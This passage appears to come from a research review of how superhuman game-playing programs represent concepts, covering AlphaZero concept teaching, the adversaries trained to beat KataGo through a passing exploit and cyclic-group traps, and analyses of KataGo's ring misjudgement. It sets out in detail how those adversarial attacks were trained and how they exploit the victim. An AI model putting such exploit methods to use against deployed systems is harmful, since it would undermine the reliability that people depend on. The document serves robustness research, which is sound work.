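A vector can satisfy all these constraints and still describe something trivial or specific to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore required each concept to be teachable. They collected prototypes, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred line satisfies the constraints for $v$, and split them at random into training and test sets. The student was the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's top move in fewer than 20% of the test positions, so it could play chess but mostly missed these ideas.

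Training adjusted the student to reduce

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x),\, \pi_s(x)\big)$$

where $\pi_t(x)$ and $\pi_s(x)$ are the move probabilities of the teacher and the student in position $x$, and KL measures how far apart they are. The researchers then counted how often the two chose the same top move on the unseen prototypes. After 50 passes through a small training set, students had reached a level that AlphaZero took between 10,000 and 250,000 further steps of self-play to reach.

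Any student might improve by copying a stronger player, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less. This is a good control, but the students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on them. Part of the gain may therefore come from prototypes being more instructive in general. The students also never see $v$, which is used only to choose their training positions. The experiment is evidence that $v$ selects useful examples, but it isn't an intervention on the network.

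A teachable concept might still be one that humans have, so the second filter tests for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection of activations. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

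The $u_i^{h}$ are the directions from human games and the $u_i^{a}$ are those from AlphaZero's games. The first term is the error left after the best reconstruction from human games, so a positive score means that AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept more accurately. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions $k$ tested.

Humans may already know a concept that passes this filter. Grandmasters may understand an idea but seldom reach positions where it applies, or they may consider it too risky. One of the published examples looks like a new combination of familiar ideas. AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. Later AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, and the sacrifice works only because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. The grandmaster who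 tried the puzzle moved the bishop directly to e3. Every player at that level knows about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, but combining them like this is very unusual.

Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may closely resemble old ones. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from humans partly in which ideas it considers relevant to a position, and they note that it puts less weight on material than humans do. When they compared one new concept with human-labelled ones, they found links to White's space and to recaptures.

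### Four grandmasters

In the study with grandmasters, each player worked on three or four concepts. For each concept, they attempted four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and four afterwards. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
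| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The fourth player improved by one puzzle. The paper gives this as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 out of 16, whereas 7 out of 15 would make it 9 points.

Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls in whole puzzles, with a net gain of 11, can't produce one below about 0.3. At that minimum, the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the result is much less certain than reported.

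The researchers divided the puzzles between the two rounds at random, which guards against deliberately easier puzzles at the end, though with so few puzzles one round could still have been easier by chance. Each player's first score served as their own baseline. The study had no comparison group, such as players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, similar to the students who had random lessons in the network experiment. Each player also had a different set of concepts, so differences between the players could come from the concepts they received.

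Schut and colleagues argue that the lesson is less likely to have primed players at this level to expect strange-looking moves, because they always look for such moves. That is plausible, but priming could still explain part of the first grandmaster's jump from none to five. The network experiment gives better evidence that the concepts are teachable, because it had a comparison group.

### What only humans know

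The method cannot find anything in $H - M$, because it represents human knowledge by the activations that human games produce in AlphaZero's own network. If people know something that the network doesn't represent, those activations have no direction for it, even when the players were relying on it. The search for new concepts also assumes that AlphaZero's preferred line is the better one, so it would treat a mistake by AlphaZero as something to learn from. If a Go program had a blind spot like KataGo's for cyclic groups, which amateurs can judge, this method would not detect it.

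Probes can hint at such gaps, because researchers can test for any concept they can define, and a low score might mean that the network lacks it. Behavioural tests are better suited to finding them, because a program that misses the only winning move has made a mistake, whatever its activations contain. For the concepts they cover, these tests and interventions can also provide evidence that a program acts on what it represents, which decoding alone cannot do.

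But researchers still choose which positions to test. Lovering and colleagues built their boards from nine patterns in the Hex literature, and Schut and colleagues started from positions in AlphaZero's own games. Researchers also need positions for interventions, both to find a direction and to see what happens when they change it. The Hex agent could have passed all of these tests and still badly misplayed a pattern that nobody had thought to include.

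## How an adversary was trained to beat KataGo, and how often it won

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, so they did not have to choose which patterns to test. They learned that Go programs had trouble with ring-shaped groups only after training an adversary that won by capturing them.

### Games against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained only the adversary, a procedure they call victim-play. In self-play, by contrast, both players improve together. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

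A frozen victim is easier to attack because it can't adapt, but people normally use these programs with fixed parameters. KataGo's developer later retrained it on cyclic positions, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new cyclic adversaries beat the retrained networks too.

The attackers could query KataGo's network but not use its parameters, so they could not start the adversary as a copy of KataGo. They started it from random parameters, which they also expected to encourage a search for weaknesses rather than produce a stronger Go player. The adversary's network had six blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's forty, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

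A random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so at first it can learn very little from the results. The adversary's network kept KataGo's additional outputs, such as the prediction of who will own each point, and it could get better at these even from games it lost.

### Predicting the victim's replies

When KataGo searches, it uses its own network to choose moves for both sides. An adversary that did the same would expect KataGo to reply as the adversary itself would. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search so that it follows a different rule on each side's turn:

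$$\text{next move} = \begin{cases} \text{a random draw from } \pi^{v} & \text{if KataGo is to move} \\ \arg\max_c \; V(c) + \alpha P(c)\dfrac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N(c)} & \text{if the adversary is to move} \end{cases}$$

$\pi^{v}$ stands for the probabilities from KataGo's policy head, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The second line is the usual search formula, with $P(c)$ supplied by the adversary's own network. Its averages and counts include only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move.

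Suppose an attack fails if KataGo makes one particular reply, to which its policy head gives a probability of 2%. A search that assumes good play from both sides will concentrate on that reply and reject the attack. The modified search includes that reply in only about one line out of fifty, so the attack keeps a high average value and the adversary plays it.

This is an accurate model of KataGo only when KataGo plays without search, because with search it finds some replies that its policy head would miss. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for each of its turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits facing a victim with 4,096 would need almost 2.5 million evaluations for every move. They used the faster version, which relies on the policy head alone, for training and for the main results,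 and the adversary sometimes missed a win as a result. The team's Go expert reviewed ten games that an adversary had lost, and in four of them it had failed to capture a ring that it could have taken at once or on its next turn. In some of these cases, its search had predicted that KataGo would not defend.

### Stronger and stronger opponents

Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early KataGo network, because it could not have learned much by starting against KataGo at full strength. They switched to a later network whenever the adversary won more than half its games, which was possible because the KataGo project publishes networks from its whole training history.

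The adversary that beat KataGo at superhuman settings was trained in 28 stages. In the first eleven, it played against successively later KataGo networks without search. In the rest, it played against the strongest network, whose search visits roughly doubled at each stage, from 2 to 131,072. It had to win 75% of its games in each of these later stages before moving on.

Wang and colleagues judged the attack by its win rate and the amount of computation it needed. An attacker with unlimited computation could train a program that beat KataGo by being better at Go overall, without revealing any particular weakness in KataGo.

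### Winning by passing

The team first trained an adversary against KataGo playing without search. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. It took one corner of the board, scattered some stones across the rest, and let KataGo surround them. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

The adversary won these games because of how computers score Go. Under the rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. The scoring program removes trapped stones only if they lie inside groups that could never be captured, even if the groups' owner passed on every turn. KataGo's groups did not meet this condition, so the adversary's scattered stones stayed on the board and the empty space around them counted for neither player. The empty space in the adversary's corner touched only the adversary's stones, so it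 counted in full.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three. After its last move in each game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Two people playing this game would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them and declare KataGo the winner. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore argues that the adversary really loses its games. But KataGo did lose under the scoring rules in force. Wang and colleagues reply that it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, that they had set it to play by them, and that they had switched off the options that make it pass the way a human player would.

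These results are still weak evidence that KataGo lacks any concept of Go. KataGo reasonably judged the scattered stones dead, as a human player would, but it was wrong about what happens to dead stones when the game stops early. Even a simple program that played random legal moves near the edge of the board could exploit this weakness, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo playing without search.

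A small amount of search also prevents most of KataGo's losses to the passing adversary. Using its standard search, the adversary won only 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits. When it simulated KataGo's search in full, it won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. It had no success at 32 or more visits, and KataGo doesn't reach superhuman strength until around 128.

The team then patched KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside permanently safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. The patch hardly changed KataGo's strength. In games against the original, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 without search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

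The patch introduced a new weakness. In a standoff that Go players call seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass, but the patched KataGo has to play. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat the patched version but lost to the original. Because a win against the patched KataGo could be a side effect of the patch, Wang and colleagues had to test their next adversary against the original too.

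### The cyclic adversary

The team repeated the whole procedure with the patch in place. Their Go expert sampled games from different points in this second training run to see how the adversary's strategy developed.

Early in training, the adversary beat weak versions of KataGo without any apparent consistent plan. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, which the adversary surrounded with single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and then lost the whole group. The group sometimes formed a ring but usually did not. This strategy worked well against KataGo without search but almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

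From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, whose safety KataGo's network greatly overestimates, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. The expert suggests that the adversary's earlier traps closed too quickly, so KataGo could find them by searching a few moves ahead. To check this, he counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 wins by an earlier adversary against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves in 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. Selection may explain some of this difference, since KataGo probably escapes the shallower traps when it searches more, and wins those games.

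The final adversary had trained for 545 million steps. It used 600 visits a move in all of these games.

| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% |
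| Original KataGo | 1,000,000 | 41 of 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10,000,000 | 36 of 50 | 72% |

The adversary did at least as well against the original as against the patched version, so the patch isn't responsible for its wins.

More search clearly helps KataGo, but the last two rows come from only 50 games each. The 95% confidence interval for the adversary's win rate at ten million visits is about 58% to 84%, which overlaps the interval at one million. The drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97% could not. The team also split KataGo's search across many parallel threads to finish these games in a reasonable time, using 1,024 threads at ten million visits. This tends to make KataGo play somewhat worse than it would with fewer threads and the same number of visits.

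Even so, search seems impractical as a defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Increasing the adversary's own search beyond 600 visits did not help it and may have made it play worse.

Most of the games are decided by a wide margin. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows a sample of games at ten million visits, in which the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it either captures a huge group or scores almost nothing.

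### What the attack cost

The passing adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14%. Because their estimate of KataGo's training compute is a lower bound, the true percentages may be smaller.

Most of the computation used to train the cyclic adversary went to running KataGo's long searches in the later stages of training. The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of the number KataGo played. A copy saved when its training had used 7.6% as much computation as KataGo's already won 94% of games against the patched version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

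Still, the adversary's 2,223 GPU-days of training is a lot of computation. KataGo's first main run took only about 500, and the resulting network beat ELF OpenGo, another program stronger than top professionals. So even though the adversary used a small share of the computation KataGo did, it could have won by playing good Go. Its results against people are better evidence of whether it did.

### Why the results form a circle

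On the Elo rating scale, a player who wins 97.3% of games against an opponent should be rated about 620 points higher. KataGo at 4,096 visits is far stronger than the best humans, so such a rating would make the adversary by far the strongest Go player in the world.

The adversary plays like a beginner. One of the authors, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The team then put it on KGS, an online Go server, where the public played over 2,300 games against it in a month. It ended up ranked about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

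The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the adversary. These results could not all occur if skill at Go were a single quantity, so the adversary's wins must come from something specific to KataGo.

When the adversary played humans, its search still predicted their moves with KataGo's network, so it might have won more often with an accurate model of each person. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would make much difference, because the adversary also transfers poorly between different versions of KataGo. And an adversary that played good Go in general could beat a novice without a close model of its opponent.

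The professionals' place in the circle is inferred partly from games between programs. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A KataGo network beat ELF OpenGo, and later KataGo networks are stronger than that one.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at 40,000 visits, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000 visits. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

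One explanation for the low win rates is that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo evaluate rings more accurately than KataGo. Another is that they share the weakness but play different moves before the trap is complete. The adversary needs more than a hundred moves to set up the trap, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so a different opponent would often play moves it hadn't predicted.

A human player's results support the second explanation for Leela Zero. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. He beat both Leela Zero and KataGo when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat three other strong programs, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

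Pelrine goes through the same stages as the adversary, but he must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position where completing the ring was good play for KataGo, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones there could escape.

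His most systematic test was against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot unconnected to the authors and the strongest bot then available on KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. He also won when he gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before the game begins. A professional given nine stones would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or computer.

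Pelrine's wins show that the attack doesn't depend on calculating KataGo's exact move probabilities, because he had no access to the victims' networks during play. Nor is it a memorised sequence of moves, because he had to adapt to different programs and starting positions. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before the adversary found it. After that, a person could learn it from game records.

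### Two related attacks

Researchers at DeepMind had developed a similar method. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from a standard quantity in game theory:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^{*} - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

Here $v^{*}$ is the result a player can guarantee with perfect play, $b(\pi)$ is the opponent against which the policy $\pi$ does worst, and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is the result $\pi$ gets against that opponent. The policy's exploitability is $v^{*} - v(\pi, b(\pi))$. Nobody can compute $b(\pi)$ for Go, but a trained opponent can approximate it. Since $\pi$ does no worse against any other opponent than against $b(\pi)$, the approximation gives a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers and colleagues train their opponent with an AlphaZero-style search that has access to the victim's policy.

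They point out that exploitability alone is a crude measure, since a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit. By that measure, KataGo's weakness for rings was much harder to find than its mistake about when to pass, because the cyclic adversary took over a hundred times as much training.

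Timbers and colleagues tested their method on AlphaZero programs they had trained themselves. Their chess programs were much weaker than the original AlphaZero. In chess, the trained opponent could exploit a network saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. The researchers think it failed against the later networks because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, the problem that Wang and colleagues' curriculum addresses.

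In Go, the method found an effective exploit however much the victim searched, though it took longer when the victim searched more. Wang and colleagues report that in a 2022 version of the work, the method won 90% of games against a victim without search and 65% against one using 800 visits. They estimate that the victim's strength at 800 visits was somewhere between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

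According to the 2020 version, the exploit in Go depends on end-of-game scoring, as the passing adversary's exploit does. AlphaZero passed on a nearly full board and lost, although human players would have removed the dead stones and given it the win. Its policy head gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly examined the move until the end. Its value head then wrongly predicted a certain win. If the later wins came about in the same way, they also provide little evidence about missing concepts.

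Lan and colleagues took a different approach and altered positions instead of training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that make no real difference. To check a change, they compared the position before, $s$, with the position after, $s'$, using a strong program with 800 visits:

$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le \eta$$

Here $V$ is the program's estimate of the chance of winning, and $\eta$ is a small tolerance. They also required each added stone to be worth no more than a pass, so that a human could see it was pointless. The attack succeeded if the victim chose a good move in the original position and a clearly losing one in the altered position.

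With two added stones, Lan and colleagues found such a position in over 90% of cases for networks without search. For KataGo with 50 visits, they found one in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they tested. In one example, KataGo switched from trying to capture a large white group to saving four of its own stones. Amateur players who checked a set of the examples agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior. Lan and colleagues regard 50 visits as enough for superhuman play, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs more.

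Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones on the board, and in these positions KataGo appears to have just chosen to play a pointless stone. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves would also have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The positions' strange history is a good reason not to treat Lan and colleagues' result as a way of beating KataGo. It matters less to the question of whether KataGo's understanding is robust, because a player who understands a position should find the right move however the position arose. But the history, rather than the extra stones, may have caused some of the errors. Giving KataGo the same stones with a plausible recent history would help separate the two effects.

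## What KataGo gets wrong about cyclic groups

The cyclic adversary wins by capturing one large ring of stones, which KataGo usually has plenty of time to save. Win rates can't explain why KataGo doesn't save it, so *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also reports analyses of individual games, tests on edited positions and comparisons of activations inside the network.

### A ring that KataGo could have saved

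Wang and colleagues describe in detail one game that they consider typical of the adversary's wins. Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player, analyzed the game, and *Adversarial policies in Go* describes that rank as expert level. KataGo played Black at 1,600 visits per move, with the patch that stops it from passing too early.

The adversary's opening moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. This was reasonable, because a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards, but it served as bait, because the stones KataGo placed around it would later form the ring.

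Elsewhere the adversary mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect this helped the trap work. KataGo was already so strong in the centre that it could ignore several of the adversary's later moves there.

From move 74, the adversary took more than a hundred moves to encircle KataGo's stones in the top left, using its own dead stones to help. Meanwhile, KataGo's stones there joined into a ring with no link to the rest of its position. At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with a simple move, which Pelrine marked, but it played elsewhere. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

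Knowing how the game ended would have made the saving move easier for Pelrine to spot. But the encirclement was visible for a long time, and he argues that any human who normally plays at KataGo's level would have found the move easily.

In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In a few games, the estimate swings wildly before it collapses. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly.

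A longer search often fails to correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it search for a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. These were hard cases, since a million visits had already failed. KataGo did better in ten similar positions from games it had lost to an earlier adversary with 1,600 visits. Given 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

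When KataGo saves a ring, it may not have recognised the danger. Pelrine reviewed ten games that the adversary lost, and in six of them it never had a clear chance to capture the ring. KataGo had broken out of the encirclement, either by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another of its groups. But these were also natural moves for a player who is far ahead and wants to finish safely. One early KataGo network often survived an earlier form of the attack because it played many defensive moves when winning, whether or not it needed them.

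### Breaking the ring with one stone

The cyclic groups that KataGo loses are also large, cut off, and wrapped around enemy stones, so any of these features, rather than the ring itself, could be the cause. A minimal pair, meaning two positions that are almost identical except that the stones form a ring in only one, can separate the effect of the ring from the effects of the other features.

The small ring from the earlier diagram can illustrate this. Here the middle black stone on the left edge has become white:

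```
| O O O O O O .
| X X X X X O .
| X O O O X O .
| O O c O X a .
| X O O b X O .
| X X X X X O .
| O O O O O O .
```

The remaining fifteen black stones are still connected, but they now form a C shape. They have the same two liberties, a and b, and the white stones inside still can't get out, because the new white stone is at the edge of the board. Black is dead in both positions and White captures with the same moves, so a player who counts liberties correctly would judge them the same way.

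Wang and colleagues made three pairs like this. They built the first by hand, with few moves available, and swapped the colours of two adjacent stones. They took the second from a real game that one of them played against KataGo, and recoloured a single stone. In both pairs, the group was dead with or without the ring. The change did not affect any group's liberties or status, or the best next moves. It left the score the same in the first pair and altered it by at most one point in the second. Even so, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently.

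In the third pair, which they adapted from one of the adversary's games, the group was alive and KataGo was winning. They moved one stone by one point, which left the ring incomplete.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, reported similar tests in comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post explaining the attack. Across many positions, KataGo's error disappeared when he broke the ring, even if he kept the inner group surrounded. The error didn't depend on whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. He also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on cyclic positions, and all three badly misjudged them. The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo therefore probably don't mean that those programs evaluate rings correctly.

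These tests were informal, and Wu did not publish how many positions he tested. But their results agree with those from the minimal pairs, and together they are good evidence that the closed loop itself triggers the error.

### Two channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues next looked for where in the network the error arises. Each of the network's 40 blocks outputs 256 channels, and a channel is a 19-by-19 grid with one number for each point on the board.

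They took nine saved versions of KataGo (the one they attacked, four earlier ones and four later ones) and ran them without search on the second pair's cyclic position. Only the last two versions had trained on cyclic positions. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how far a version $B$ differed from the attacked version $A$:

$$D_\ell = \frac{\max_i \left|z^{B}_{\ell,i} - z^{A}_{\ell,i}\right|}{\max_i \left|z^{A}_{\ell,i}\right|}$$

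Here $z_{\ell,i}$ is the $i$-th activation at that layer. Dividing by the largest activation matters because activations grow with depth, so raw differences would be larger in later layers anyway.

The versions differed little up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent one differed slightly from the others, and clearly from about layer 16. By layers 21 and 22, both retrained versions were distinct from the rest. The researchers also compared the versions after averaging each channel over the board, and again found the split at about layer 21. Versions that continued ordinary training changed much less, so extra training alone doesn't explain the difference.

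At layer 26, two channels differed between the attacked network and the most recent retrained one at every point on the board. Wang and colleagues label these channels M4 and K15 after their places in the plot. The researchers then compared activations within each minimal pair, using only the attacked network. They also tested a control in which the ring was already broken and only the latest move changed.

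| Position | What changes | State of the group | Response of M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead | Strong |
| From an author's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead | Strong |
| Adapted from the adversary's game | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Clear but fainter |
| Same game, ring already broken | The latest move | No ring in either position | Nothing unusual |

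Retraining changed these channels much as breaking the ring did. The retrained network's values in M4 and K15 for a complete ring were closer to the older network's values for a broken ring.

With hundreds of channels in each layer, a single comparison will always show a few large differences. The same two channels are unlikely to stand out by chance in all three pairs and not in the control. But three pairs and one control are very few positions, and they don't show how the channels respond to rings of other sizes or in other parts of the board.

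Wang and colleagues also warn that the problem may start before layer 26, because the networks begin to differ earlier. They suggest trying to change the two channels, but they did not test whether this would change KataGo's evaluation. The channels may therefore reflect an error made elsewhere in the network.

M4 and K15 might be tracking KataGo's estimate of who is winning rather than detecting rings. In the first two pairs, breaking the ring changes that estimate sharply, so the channels would respond strongly. In the third, KataGo is winning with or without the ring, so they would respond less, and in the control they would barely change. Retraining would change their responses because the new network evaluates rings more accurately.

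The design of the network makes this plausible. Wu describes layers that take the average and the maximum of a channel over the whole board and use them to adjust every point of other channels. These layers can spread a fact about the whole game, such as who is ahead, to every point at once, which could produce a board-wide difference like the one in M4 and K15. A ring detector could use the same layers, so their presence doesn't settle what the channels represent.

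Wang and colleagues explain the fainter response in the third pair differently. They suggest that the group is alive anyway, so the illusion created by the ring matters less. This explanation also treats the channels as a measure of safety, because a detector of shape alone should respond equally to living and dead rings.

### Counting the same liberties twice

Wu has a hypothesis about how the illusion arises. A group's true number of liberties is the size of a set:

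$$L = \Big|\bigcup_{s} E(s)\Big|$$

Here $s$ runs over the stones in the group, and $E(s)$ is the set of empty points next to $s$. Each empty point counts once, even if several stones touch it.

KataGo's network would have difficulty computing this directly. It consists mainly of 3×3 convolutions, calculations that combine the numbers at each point only with those at the eight points around it. Apart from the whole-board layers, information can therefore travel only one point per convolution. Wu suggests that the network learns to pass running totals along the stones of a group:

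$$m_{s \to t} = e(s) + \sum_{u \neq t} m_{u \to s}$$

Here $e(s)$ is the number of empty points next to stone $s$, and $m_{s \to t}$ is the total that $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$. The sum adds the totals $s$ has received from its other neighbours in the group. If a total of 3 arrives from the east and the stone touches one empty point, the stone passes 4 to the west. Wu's version also corrects for empty points that touch the group on several sides.

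This way of counting liberties works if the group is a line or has branches, because a total that moves away from a stone never comes back to it. In a ring the total does come back, and it has no record of which liberties it already includes, so they can be counted again.

The sixteen-stone ring from the first diagram is a toy example with two liberties, a and b. Suppose the network passes a single total around the ring in one direction, one stone per step, and counts each liberty at only one of the stones it touches. After 16 steps, or one lap, the total is 2, which is correct. It then rises to 4 after 32 steps and 6 after 48. The white group inside has only two liberties, so a ring with six would easily win the race to capture, but this ring is actually dead.

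These numbers are not measurements of KataGo. Its network has 40 blocks with two of these convolutions each, so a total can take at most about 80 steps. That is enough for five laps of a sixteen-stone ring but only two of a forty-stone ring, though two laps would still turn six liberties into twelve.

If Wu is right, the count should go wrong in a later layer when the ring is longer, because the total takes more steps to travel around it. The late split between the retrained and older networks fits this idea, but it also fits any explanation in which the network needs many layers to recognise a large shape. Measuring which layer the error first appears in for rings of different lengths would be a better test.

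The faulty method could survive training because it almost never gives a wrong answer. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, and that a notable one appears in professional play only every few years. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, but a few layers are enough to recognise them. To count correctly around large rings, the network would have to track where each total has been, which takes up capacity and rarely helps it win. Programmers make a similar mistake when they write code to search a graph and forget to mark the places it has already visited.

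Wu is more than 70% confident that this is broadly what happens, but he says he has no direct confirmation. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that the explanation seems incomplete, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, because KataGo handles those problems correctly when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. That difference is good evidence that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties repeatedly. The network might instead overrate rings because most of the large enclosing groups in its training games were alive.

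The argument about convolutions can't be the whole explanation either, because *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that a transformer-based Go program also lost to cyclic attacks. A transformer can compare distant points directly, without passing totals from neighbour to neighbour. But it could still learn a shortcut that fails on rings, and Wu's point about the rarity of rings applies to it too.

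### Liberties and ladders in the input

Wu's hypothesis also has to account for KataGo's input, which already gives the exact number of liberties for any group that has one, two or three, including the toy ring. These counts take up three of the input's 18 maps of the board.

Other maps deal with ladders. A ladder is a chase in which the defender has only one move that might escape and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat, so the stones run diagonally across the board until they hit the edge or other stones. Beginners learn ladders early, but Go networks often misjudge them because the outcome can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. A conventional algorithm works out ladders for KataGo and marks the stones that the opponent can capture this way. Two more maps show areas that are safe even if their owner passes on every turn.

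Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, describe the liberty and ladder inputs as fixes for known weaknesses. Even before the cyclic attack, Go programs without a liberty input occasionally failed to notice that a very large group was one or two moves from capture, in positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly.

The inputs also make KataGo's abilities harder to interpret. A probe that decodes "this group has two liberties" from KataGo's early layers may be reading a number the programmers supplied. Evidence that KataGo has learned to count liberties must come from groups with four or more.

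But if KataGo receives the exact count once a ring is down to three liberties, its estimate should fall then. Often it falls only when the ring has one liberty left, one move before capture. Overcounting liberties doesn't easily explain this delay.

A miscount of eyes might explain why KataGo's estimate often collapses so late. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero, Wu recommends investigating eyes before liberties. He thinks the same error affects both, and that a network that counts part of an eye several times on the way round a ring will treat the group as certainly alive. An input of "two liberties" wouldn't contradict this, since a group whose only liberties are two one-point eyes is alive, but an input of "one liberty" would, because two eyes always provide at least two. But the search can also very easily find a capture on the next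 move, which might be the entire reason for the late collapse.

Giving the network exact liberty counts above three would help only if it is miscounting liberties. If it miscounts eyes instead, it could have the right number of liberties and still judge a dead ring to be alive. Wang and colleagues also point out that programmers can't write an input for a weakness that nobody has found yet.

### A missing concept or a misread one

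*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* concludes that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. The main evidence is that programs kept losing to new cyclic attacks, even after training on many cyclic positions. But two channels in KataGo seem to contradict this conclusion, because they respond when a ring is complete and not when it is already broken.

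The contradiction depends on what it means to represent a ring. KataGo's activations must differ somewhere between a ring and a broken ring, because one stone sharply changes its evaluation and identical activations would produce identical evaluations.

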